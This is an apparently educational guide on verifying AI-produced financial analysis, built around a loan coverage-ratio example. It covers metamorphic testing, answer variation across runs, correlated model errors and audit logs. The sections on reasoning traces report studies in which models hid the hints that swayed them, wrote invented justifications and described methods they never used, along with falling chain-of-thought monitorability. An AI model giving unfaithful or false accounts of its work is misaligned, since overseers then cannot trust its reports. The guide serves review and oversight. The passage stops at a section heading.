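Few business questions can be checked this way. Year 1's cash flow of 290,000 is a forecast, and no calculation can confirm it today. Even the actual figure a year later may not show whether the forecast was good. The forecast may have been reasonable even if a storm closes the factory and the company earns only 250,000, and a result of exactly 290,000 may be luck.

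Recommendations are even harder to check. If an AI advises the lender to approve the loan at 8.5%, two experienced bankers may disagree about the advice even after the borrower has repaid. A reviewer can check parts of the recommendation, such as whether the AI used the right historical figures and whether it followed the bank's rules, but these checks don't prove that the advice is good.

Many requests produce answers that are only partly easy to check. Chen and colleagues give the example of the shortest route between two points on a large map. It is easy to confirm that every road on the proposed route exists, but hard to confirm that no other route is shorter. Requests for a complete list have the same problem because it is hard to confirm that nothing is missing, as with the three tenancies that an AI left off its list.

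### Changing an input and predicting the effect

Chen and colleagues proposed *metamorphic testing* for cases like the shortest route. The tester may not know the right answer, but often knows how it should change, or stay the same, when the input changes. On two-way roads, for example, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If a program gives 34 in one direction and 31 in the other, at least one answer is wrong. In *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline*, Duque-Torres and Pfahl (2023) call such a rule a *metamorphic relation*, meaning the change expected in the output when the input changes in a specific way.

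A correct answer can also be the starting point for finding a fault. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a program looks up numbers in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly halving the list. A mistake in one line makes it skip a number whenever it moves to the upper half. It still finds 25 in the right place, so an ordinary test would pass. In metamorphic testing, the tester assumes the program may still have a fault and searches for 25's neighbors, 18 and 40. The program reports that neither is in the list.

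The next table shows what happens to the loan under four changes.

| Change to the inputs | Correct calculation | Year 1 left out | Average instead of lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.35 |
| Year 1's cash cut to 100,000 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| Every cash flow doubled | 2.32 | 2.56 | 2.70 |
| Year 5's cash raised to 500,000 | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.45 |
| Years listed in reverse order | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.35 |

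Cutting year 1's cash to 100,000 is the best of these tests because it exposes both errors. The lowest ratio should become 100,000 divided by 250,456, or 0.40. An analysis that leaves out year 1 will give the same answer as before, while one that uses an average will give 1.20, a drop that a careless reader might count as a pass.

Doubling every cash flow exposes neither error, because the average ratio and the lowest ratio of the last four years both double, just as the lowest ratio overall should. The lender sees 1.28 become 2.56, as predicted, and feels falsely reassured. Before running a metamorphic test, it helps to work out how a likely mistake would affect the answer. If the answer would change in the same way with or without the mistake, the test cannot detect it.

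The last two changes should have no effect on the lowest ratio, so the lender doesn't need to know the payment to use them. Raising year 5's cash exposes the averaging error because improving a good year raises the average but not the lowest ratio. Reversing the order exposes the missing year if the AI skips whichever row comes first, because it then skips year 5 and the answer drops from 1.28 to 1.16. If the AI instead skips the row labeled "year 1", reversing the order doesn't change the answer.

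A failed test doesn't always mean a faulty calculation, because the prediction may be wrong. For example, raising year 5's cash won't change the answer for this loan, but it could for a borrower whose worst year is year 5. Duque-Torres and Pfahl say that generating relations, choosing among them and understanding violations are still hard to automate fully. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023), which studies why programs violate these relations, warns that the number of test cases may grow exponentially as testers add relations. For a single loan, two or three well-chosen changes are enough.

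### When the second question starts a new calculation

Chen and colleagues devised their method for programs, which a tester can run again with the same instructions. An AI system may not work that way. If the lender resubmits the loan with year 1's cash set to 100,000, the system may write a new script or choose a different method, and its answers can vary between runs even for the same question. The second script might include year 1 and correctly return 0.40. The test would then pass even though the first answer, 1.28, is still wrong.

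A failure is just as hard to interpret. If the second answer is 1.20, the system averaged the ratios this time, but it may have used the correct method before. A repeated query, like a test deck, therefore tests how the system tends to handle this kind of problem, and not necessarily the answer under review. Both are useful to a bank deciding whether to use a system, particularly if the bank tests it on many loans.

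The lender can tie the test more closely to the answer in two ways. If the AI has left a script or a workbook with live formulas, the lender can change year 1's cash there and rerun the original calculation. If the lender will get only a chat reply, the original request can ask for both the lowest ratio on the forecast and the lowest ratio if year 1 brings in 100,000. The AI will probably use the same method for both, though this isn't guaranteed. A reply of "1.28 and 1.28" would reveal the omission.

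If the lender has the 1.28 but no file supporting it, dividing 290,000 by 250,456 is a better use of the next minute than asking again.

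## Comparing repeated runs and second AI systems

One division can refute an answer about a five-year loan, but many analyses have no such shortcut. If a rebuild would take days, a reviewer may want an AI system to do the checking. There are three ways to arrange this:

- The reviewer can ask the same system again in a new conversation, which tests whether its answer is stable. If five runs all return 1.28, the figure wasn't a fluke, but it may still be wrong.
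- The reviewer can give the original request and data to a different system without mentioning the first answer. This tests whether another system interprets the task the same way and gets the same result.
- The reviewer can show a second system the first one's work and ask for criticism, which tests whether it can find a fault. If the work is only "1.28", the critic has almost nothing to read.

All three checks are weaker if the systems tend to make the same mistakes.

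### Why the same request gives different answers

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested data analysis by six models at four settings and found that the output differed between runs even at the same settings.

The main reason is sampling. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose when the model reaches the last formula in the loan workbook, it gives `MIN` a probability of 90% and `AVERAGE` 10%. About one run in ten will then average the ratios. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the software favors likely tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one.

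Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, because computers round most decimals and the order of addition can affect the last digit. In a typical programming language, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Companies that run large models process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can decide which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

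### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose a system is wrong 30% of the time about whether a loan passes, and the lender takes the majority answer from three runs. If the errors are independent, exactly two runs are wrong 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 18.9% of the time and all three are wrong 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time, so the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time. If the runs always fail on the same loans, the majority is still wrong 30% of the time.

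Most real cases lie in between. Suppose a quarter of the loans have confusing terms, and each run is wrong on 90% of those and 10% of the rest. The average error rate is still 30%.

| Errors | Majority wrong | All three runs agree | Wrong when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 21.6% | 37% | 7% |
| Concentrated in confusing loans | 26.4% | 73% | 25% |
| Fully shared | 30% | 100% | 30% |

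The last column matters most to a reviewer, because a lender who assumes independence will think a unanimous answer has a 7% chance of being wrong when it could be 25%.

Agreement on a figure is usually better evidence than agreement on yes or no, because a figure can be wrong in more ways. Two faulty runs might give 1.28 and 1.35, and the difference would alert the lender. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed tests in which models answered each question 50 times. Agreement predicted correctness better on contest mathematics, where the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999, than on science questions with four options.

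Agreement between runs was a weak guide on both. With GPT-4.1, at least 80% of the runs agreed in 77% of the science tests, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those tests. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so that 48% is not a reliable estimate for current ones. But repetition can only expose errors that vary between runs, so it will miss a misreading that the system makes every time.

### Programs that failed together

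Engineers faced the same problem decades ago, when they hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program without discussing it with each other. The researchers gave them all the same function for comparing decimals, because in an earlier experiment different orders of calculation had produced tiny differences that looked like failures.

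In a million random tests, six of the programs never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. Some students had made the same geometry mistake, forgetting that three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as if it is 0.

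In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents from several companies wrote in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

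Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed an average of 387 times per million tests, while a group of three deciding by majority vote failed an average of 131 times. In 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups, the majority was never wrong.

### Shared mistakes between language models

Other studies give less reason to trust a vote among models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the matching figure for legal questions was 87%. A vote among its 15 models was right on 84.3% of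 the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent judges a panel of AI judges is worth. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent judges. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time.

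These results seem to conflict with the success of voting among programs because the studies use different baselines. Ron and colleagues compare groups with the average program, while the studies of panels mostly compare them with the best model. In Kohli's main test, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, the best 71.8% and the panel 72.0%. A vote therefore protects a reviewer who doesn't know which system is best at the task, but one who does know may lose accuracy by letting weaker systems outvote the best one.

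Voting also can't produce an answer that none of the runs or systems gave, which limits its accuracy. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could have been right on more than 94.8% of the problems.

It is common advice to pick the second system from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much this can help. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

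*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two AI systems each have an error rate of 30% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 16.6% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 14.5%. Lowering both error rates to 20%, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 9.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations for pairs within and across model families, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Same-family pairs jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, and mixed pairs 8.9%. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse. So accuracy matters most when choosing a second system, but it also helps if the system comes from a different company.

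Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that works when nobody knows the right answer. The lender asks in one conversation whether the lowest ratio is at least 1.20, and in another whether it is below 1.20. If the system answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong. ICAEW similarly suggests repeating a question in slightly different words. Neither test catches a consistent mistake, because a system that always leaves out year 1 will answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

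### Many analysts, one dataset

Different answers don't always mean that someone made a mistake. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 29 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

Bertran and colleagues then ran about 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets, including the soccer one. An AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses for faults such as invented results or measuring the wrong quantity. The results of the rest still differed, including in the direction of the effect in one dataset.

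Gao and Xiao (2026) show in *When AI Analysts Disagree* that one reasonable choice can cause most of the disagreement. They gave 150 agents ten years of trading data for a large investment fund and asked, among other things, how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it grew 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. Both can be right, because a rising share price can increase the dollar volume even when fewer shares are traded. The choice between dollars and shares accounted for 95% of the variation in the answers.

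The wording of a prompt can also change an AI system's conclusion while barely changing its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two agents test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, with 20 runs each. The agents' estimates were broadly similar to those of human teams. When the researchers told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which Claude Code declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates barely changed. A reviewer should therefore compare the figures before the conclusions, and should set in advance the rule for drawing conclusions from the figures, which for the loan is the 1.20 threshold.

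### Sorting a spread of answers

Suppose five runs give the loan's lowest ratio as 1.16, 1.16, 1.07, 1.28 and 1.35.

| Answer | How the run got it | Is it a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 (two runs) | Lowest of five years, before tax | Not if the contract uses cash flow before tax |
| 1.07 | Deducted 21,500 of tax from year 1 | Not if the contract uses cash flow after tax |
| 1.28 | Left out year 1 | Yes, unless the test starts in year 2 |
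| 1.35 | Averaged the years | Yes, because the request was for the lowest |

Averaging the answers is the worst response. The loan would pass at the average of 1.20, even though it fails at both 1.16 and 1.07.

Grouping the answers by method is better, but it requires each run to list its choices or supply its script. Runs that made the same choices should agree closely, so a large gap within a group suggests a mistake. In Gao and Xiao's volume test, the middle half of all estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, but among agents using the same measure it spanned at most 0.25 points.

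The reviewer then rejects the methods that contradict the request or the contract. If the remaining answers all lead to the same decision, as 1.16 and 1.07 do, the reviewer can act without deciding which method is better. If they don't, the person responsible for the decision has to choose a method and justify that choice by something other than the answer the method produces.

Gao and Xiao built a system that guards against choosing a method because of the result it gives. One agent lists the possible choices, another rejects the invalid ones before any results exist, and a script then runs combinations of the remaining choices. They applied it to ten published studies at a median cost of $56 each. The direction of the published effect mostly stayed the same, but the effect was often no longer statistically significant.

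A narrow spread of results can still hide a choice that every run made. All 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend to the data. No agent calculated relative changes, although 58% of the human teams in an earlier study had done so. Gao and Xiao concede that their instructions may have encouraged this.

### AI systems as reviewers

Early tests of AI reviewers gave mixed results. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave 20 systems a simple spreadsheet with 12 seeded errors. Individual systems found between 2 and 12 of the errors. The average was 67%, close to the rate for human reviewers. Many systems missed a unit price of 50 that should have been 500. In a harder test with four faulty formulas, no system found the two that returned the wrong variable.

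Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* that GPT-4 flagged every faulty financial statement in their sample. But when a statement contained one error, GPT-4 identified the faulty entry only 74% of the time. GPT-4 had planted the errors itself, which may have made them easier for it to notice.

These models are now far out of date, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of how often the systems available in late 2026 detect seeded spreadsheet errors.

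More recently, in Gao and Xiao's system, one agent reviewed the code that another had written. Across the ten studies, the reviewing agents reported five errors serious enough to make the results untrustworthy and about 40 other major problems. They caught two faulty statistical tests that would have produced plausible numbers before the researchers reviewed the work. No one knows how many errors the agents missed, because nobody had deliberately planted errors in the code.

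The same researchers found open-ended criticism much less useful. When the 150 agents revised their market analyses after written AI reviews, 42% changed their measure, but the spread of answers hardly changed. The code reviewers had a definite list of choices to check the code against, which may explain why they did better. A reviewer of the loan analysis should likewise get the request, the contract and specific questions, such as whether all five years are included.

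An AI reviewer may also favor its own work. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that AI judges prefer their own text. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company. Each judge marked other models' answers against its own, so shared mistakes were enough to inflate the scores.

### What happens when agents see each other's work

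In the last stage of their experiment, Gao and Xiao showed the agents the five top-rated reports. Many agents then switched methods, apparently by imitation: 87% of those that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. In trial runs where the agents weren't isolated, some had found and copied other agents' results, so agreement between those agents would have given a reviewer no evidence that the results were correct.

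A second system that sees how the first one took a shortcut, such as typing in a figure instead of calculating it, might copy the shortcut.

### Keeping the second system from seeing the first answer

The following procedure gets an independent answer before it asks for any criticism.

1. Write down what the request specifies and settle anything it leaves open, such as whether cash flow is before or after tax. Add these decisions to the request.
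2. Choose the most accurate system available for the task, preferably from a different company, and start a new conversation with its memory turned off. Supply the request and the original files. Leave out the first answer, the first system's workbook and hints such as "we expect this to pass". If the system is an agent, give it a separate folder.
3. Ask for enough detail to compare. For the loan, that means the inputs used, the annual payment, the five ratios and the lowest one.
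4. Save both results, then have a person or a short script compare them item by item, allowing for rounding. Even if they match, divide year 1's cash flow by the payment, because both systems may have dropped the same year.
5. Trace each difference to the data or the contract, as an auditor does with a shadow model. Don't show either system the other's answer and ask it to reconsider, because it may simply switch.
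6. Only then ask for criticism, in another new conversation. Supply the request and the work without saying which system produced it. In a separate conversation, give the same critic a copy with a planted error, such as a missing year. If it misses that error, its approval of the real analysis is worth very little.

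## What a reasoning trace can and cannot show

Many AI systems write out some reasoning, called a *reasoning trace* or *chain of thought*, before they answer. For the loan, the system might restate the request, divide some cash flows by the payment and arrive at 1.28. If the lender has no workbook, the trace may be its only account of the calculation.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model writes one token at a time, and everything it has already written can affect the next one. Once it has written "320,000 / 250,456 = 1.28", it can reuse the 1.28 without calculating it again. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that people used to get this kind of working by telling a chatbot to "think step by step", while developers now train reasoning models to write it before answering. The training rewards good final answers, so it favors text that helps the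 model reach them, whether or not that text gives readers an accurate account of how it did so.

Developers could also reward good-looking traces, but a model might then learn to write traces that merely look good. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI tries to avoid putting strong training pressure on the traces so that they stay informative.

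A spreadsheet formula determines the value in its cell. If `=MIN(D3:D6)` returns 1.28 because the range omits one of five years, correcting the range changes the answer. The text in a reasoning trace only makes some next tokens more likely than others. A model can list all five ratios correctly, write "lowest of all five years", and still give the wrong answer of 1.28. It can also do part of the calculation internally without writing it in the trace.

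In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers examined the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model estimated the sum and, in parallel, worked out its last digit, then combined the two to get 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described a valid method that it hadn't used, the one children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

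Claude gave this description after answering, so the finding doesn't show that a trace written before the answer would be equally inaccurate. But it is another reason not to rely on an explanation requested afterward.

### Raw traces and summaries

A raw trace is the text the model wrote, including false starts and changes of mind. Many products show a summary instead, which can leave out decisions that the reader needs to check. Suppose the raw trace for the loan includes "Year 1 gives 1.16, but that looks like a start-up year, so I'll leave it out." The lender would know to check whether the contract exempts year 1. A summary might shorten this to "I calculated the yearly ratios and took the lowest", without mentioning that the model had excluded year 1.

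Anthropic and OpenAI give customers at most a summary of the reasoning trace from their current commercial models. Full traces come mostly from *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, so their developers can't keep the trace private. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, collected traces from 12 of these, including models from DeepSeek and Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Anthropic also gave access to the full trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and OpenAI used that model as one of three outside comparisons in its December 2025 tests.

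As a result, outside researchers have tested traces mainly on open-weight and older models rather than the commercial systems a lender is most likely to use now. Their results also don't show how much a summary leaves out.

### Planting a hint

Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it reports what actually determined the answer. They usually can't observe what determined it, so they introduce an influence themselves and see whether the trace mentions it:

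1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say D.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to another option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. They count how many of those traces mention the hint.

If the hint changes 200 answers and 50 of their traces mention it, the faithfulness rate is 25%. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. The unfaithful traces were substantially longer on average than the faithful ones, so a long trace is not a sign of faithfulness.

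Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing the wrong answers the hints pointed to. They learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most settings their traces mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. The traces often contained invented arguments for the wrong answer. These are harder for a reviewer to deal with than a missing explanation, because they read like real reasoning.

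Both models are well out of date. Young's newer study tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six types of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Larger models did not acknowledge hints consistently more often.

DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that the AI judge that read the traces counted more kinds of acknowledgment. The choice of judge affects the score. When Young used keyword matching and a panel of three other AI judges on the same cases, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. These percentages are therefore better for comparing models within one study than for estimating how often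 a trace leaves something out.

The differences between types of hint are more useful to a lender. A supposedly stolen answer key was acknowledged in the trace 79.4% of the time, an expert's opinion 53.9%, and a claim that the model itself had given a certain answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5%. A lender who writes "last time you told me 1.28" is giving this last kind of hint, and the trace may not show that it had any effect.

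### The trace and the reply

Young's companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), compares the trace with the reply the user sees. When models followed a hint, words related to it appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both the trace and the reply in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B's traces contained such words 93% of the time, but its replies never did.

The method is crude because one of its search terms, "source", could appear in a trace for other reasons. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that someone who can see the trace should read it rather than rely on the explanation in the reply.

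Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, and reports that when given a hint, they mentioned it only 20.7% of the time. This figure covers every trial with a hint, including those in which the model ignored it. In one example, a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Gross Domestic Product" and didn't mention the tag, which had not changed its answer.

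When a model didn't mention the hint, the hint usually seems not to have influenced its answer. In the main experiment, models didn't mention the hint in 3,008 trials, and they chose the hinted answer in only 382 of those, or 13%. Mehta's conclusion that about 80% of influences go unreported is therefore too strong.

| Study | Models | Cases counted | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The model used the hint | 25% |
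| Anthropic | DeepSeek R1 | The model used the hint | 39% |
| Young | 12 open-weight models | The answer switched to the hinted one | 69.7% |
| Mehta | 11 leading models | Every trial with a hint | 20.7% |

Mehta also asked the models afterward whether they had noticed any hints, and in 99.4% of trials they said yes, but the question itself may have invited that answer. In a separate test, Mehta told models to look for hints in questions that contained none, and they reported finding one 68.2% of the time. For the same reason, it is better for a lender to ask for a list of the years and their ratios, which the lender can check, than to ask "did you leave out a year?"

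### What the hint tests don't measure

A model might switch answers by chance. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each type of hint, so some switches probably had nothing to do with the hint. In those cases, a trace that didn't mention the hint would be accurate. Guan and colleagues avoid this problem by asking each question 30 times with the hint or other change and 30 times without. They use some of the runs to decide whether the change had a real effect and the rest to measure that effect. *CRoS* (2026), which tests a way of training models to write more faithful traces, reduces the problem by using open-ended questions, because a model is less likely to give the hinted answer to those by chance.

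The studies by Anthropic, Young and Mehta all use multiple-choice exam questions. None of them measures how often a trace for a loan or a forecast contains a wrong number, leaves out a year or describes a method the model didn't use. A rate of 25% in these studies therefore doesn't mean that 75% of the figures in a financial trace are wrong.

Mehta illustrates the idea with a sum. A hint gives 40 as the answer to 15 + 27, and the model writes "15 + 27 = 40" without mentioning the hint. A reader who adds the two numbers will get 42 and reject the answer, without needing to know about the hint.

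### When a model needs to write out the steps

The hint tests may also understate how faithful traces are on real work. Anthropic points out that its questions were too easy to require a trace. If a model can answer without a trace, the one it writes may have little to do with its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and two 2025 studies that found traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to do the task.

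Researchers can test whether a model relies on its reasoning trace by planting an error in the trace and seeing what the model writes next, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) does. If the error carries through to the answer, the model was using the trace. The review *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study in which answers depended more on the trace when problems required more computation.

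Anthropic's experiment seems to contradict this, since traces were less faithful on its harder questions. But a question can be hard because it needs obscure knowledge, and writing out steps doesn't help much with that. The loan's five divisions are easy enough for a model to do without writing them down. A 30-year loan with monthly payments has 360 balances, each depending on the one before, and calculating them all that way would be much harder.

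Mistakes accumulate in long written calculations. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Yiu, 2026) tested 12 models on a task that required tracking a series of exact steps. They were right 17–42% of the time with written reasoning alone and 76–94% with software tools. Without tools, accuracy fell below half somewhere between 19 and 31 steps. A loan schedule is another kind of task, so its error rate could be quite different, but for 360 balances the lender should ask for executed code rather than a longer trace.

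A trace can be faithful, meaning that it determines the answer, and still be wrong. For example, the model may write a ratio incorrectly and then rely on it to reach the answer.

### Monitorability

OpenAI prefers to measure *monitorability* rather than faithfulness. Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace, usually another AI system, can predict something about the model's behavior, such as whether it cheated. Guan and colleagues illustrate the difference with long multiplication. A model may use the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down, which leaves the trace incomplete, but any reader can fill in the step.

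A lender reading the reasoning trace for a loan analysis can easily do a division that the trace leaves out, but can't fill in an unstated choice, such as whether the model used cash flow before or after tax.

OpenAI's December 2025 suite has 13 evaluations of three kinds. Some change the task, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can identify why the model's behavior changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a math problem that requires certain theorems, and test whether the monitor can identify which solution the model used. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a property of the result, such as cheating on a coding task.

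The score is the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the trace than with only the model's actions and final output. They also did better when the model reasoned for longer. Anthropic's finding that unfaithful traces were longer doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because OpenAI compared levels of reasoning effort, not individual traces. If a product offers a higher reasoning setting, it is probably worth using for an analysis that someone will review.

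OpenAI also tried asking follow-up questions, which helped. But most of the extra information appeared in the new trace rather than the new answer, so a customer who can't see raw traces would gain less.

These results were encouraging, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. GPT-6 Astra was also the best agent in the financial modeling benchmark described earlier, so the system that builds the best workbooks may write less informative traces.

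OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that the decline will continue. As models get better at predicting text, they can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some design changes have the same effect. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of unreleased models and reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

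The decline in how informative traces are may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. This training improved monitorability in three models whose traces had become less informative.

Even a perfectly monitorable trace wouldn't show that the loan calculation is correct. If a trace lists four ratios and ends with 1.28, a reader can predict the answer from it very well even though the answer is wrong.

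### Reading the loan's trace

Suppose the lender receives the following trace:

> The lender wants the lowest ratio of all five years. The payment is 250,456, due at the end of each year. Dividing cash flow by the payment gives 1.28, 1.36, 1.44 and 1.52. The lowest is 1.28, which is above 1.20, so the loan passes.

The trace reads well, and every ratio in it is correct. To review it, the lender copies out the interpretation, the data range, the assumptions and the intermediate figures, then checks each against something other than the trace itself.

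| What to extract | What the trace contains | What to check it against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Lowest ratio, threshold of 1.20 | The request | Correct |
| Data range | "All five years", but four ratios | The five cash flows in the original file | Year 1 is missing |
| Assumptions | Payment at the end of each year; nothing about tax | The contract | Timing correct, tax unknown |
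| Intermediate figures | Payment of 250,456 and four ratios | The lender's own calculation | All correct |
| Answer | 1.28 | The lowest of the five recalculated ratios | Wrong: it should be 1.16 |

The lender finds the error by counting the ratios and matching them to the years in the file. Recalculating the figures in the trace would not find it, because they are all correct. With a longer analysis, it helps to number the rows and tick off each one that appears in the trace.

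The lender should again write down what the request requires before reading the trace. Someone who reads the trace's "all five years" first may assume the range is correct and go straight to checking the divisions.

If the trace instead contains "average ratio over the life of the loan", the lender can see that the model answered a different question. A trace is most useful in this case, because the misreading can't be detected from the figure 1.35 alone. The lender can correct the request and start again without checking the arithmetic.

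The trace could also list all five ratios, including 1.16, and still end with 1.28. The lender should then reject the answer, but shouldn't assume that the last line contains the only mistake. Recalculating everything is safer than changing 1.28 to 1.16 and accepting the rest.

If every item checks out, the lender can accept the 1.16 because the recalculation gave the same result. The trace only saved time, by showing which figures to recalculate. For anything it doesn't mention, such as tax, the lender still has to check the contract or ask for the calculation again with that choice specified.

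With a summary, the lender can follow the same steps but will probably have fewer figures to extract. If the summary gives no figures, the lender should ask for the answer itself to include the payment and the five ratios.

Some sentences in a trace describe actions, such as "I checked the cash flows against the business plan." A model can write that without having opened the plan, and recalculating the ratios won't reveal whether it did. To find out, the lender needs a log recorded outside the model.

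## What a log of sources and actions can prove

If the software running an AI system records every file the system opens, the lender can look for the business plan in that record. If the plan isn't there, the system's claim to have checked it is probably false.

A record like this is part of an *audit trail*. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record of events and decisions. "Tamper-evident" means a reader can tell if someone has changed an entry. For a single analysis, the lender mainly needs a *provenance log*, a record of the data, tools and actions that went into a result, with the time of each and who was responsible for it.

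Somebody has to ask for such a log. *Internal control in electronic accounting systems* (1965), a guide by the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, notes that a computer can process transactions without printing anything. Printing a list of them took extra machine time, so companies were tempted to drop it.

### Why a debugging log is not enough

Most software keeps some kind of log, but programmers usually write it for themselves. *Audit Trails in Voting Machines*, a commentary on a *Wired* article, describes a log that election officials tried to use. It recorded events inconsistently, and some of its data was wrong. The officials couldn't tell one ballot's "deck zero" from another's, and uncommon but expected events produced alarming messages such as "Lost deck!"

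The commentary speculates that this happened because the company's managers, under political pressure to provide an audit trail, told the programmers only to produce some kind of log file, so the programmers added a few lines to their existing debugging log. A debugging log mostly records unusual events, in whatever format helps the programmer, whereas an audit trail has to record every essential event, normal or not, in a fixed format that an outsider can follow.

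The difference matters for the loan because a program that drops year 1 still runs normally. It reads four rows, and a debugging log might contain only "data loaded" and "done".

A log also needs to be made while the AI system is working. *On Auditing Audit Trails*, in Communications of the ACM, criticizes voting-machine vendors who met a legal requirement for a paper trail by printing one after the polls closed, from the machine's own electronic records. If the machine had recorded a vote wrongly, the paper would have repeated the mistake. A log that a lender requests after an AI system has answered could repeat the system's mistakes in the same way.

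### Writing the loan in W3C PROV

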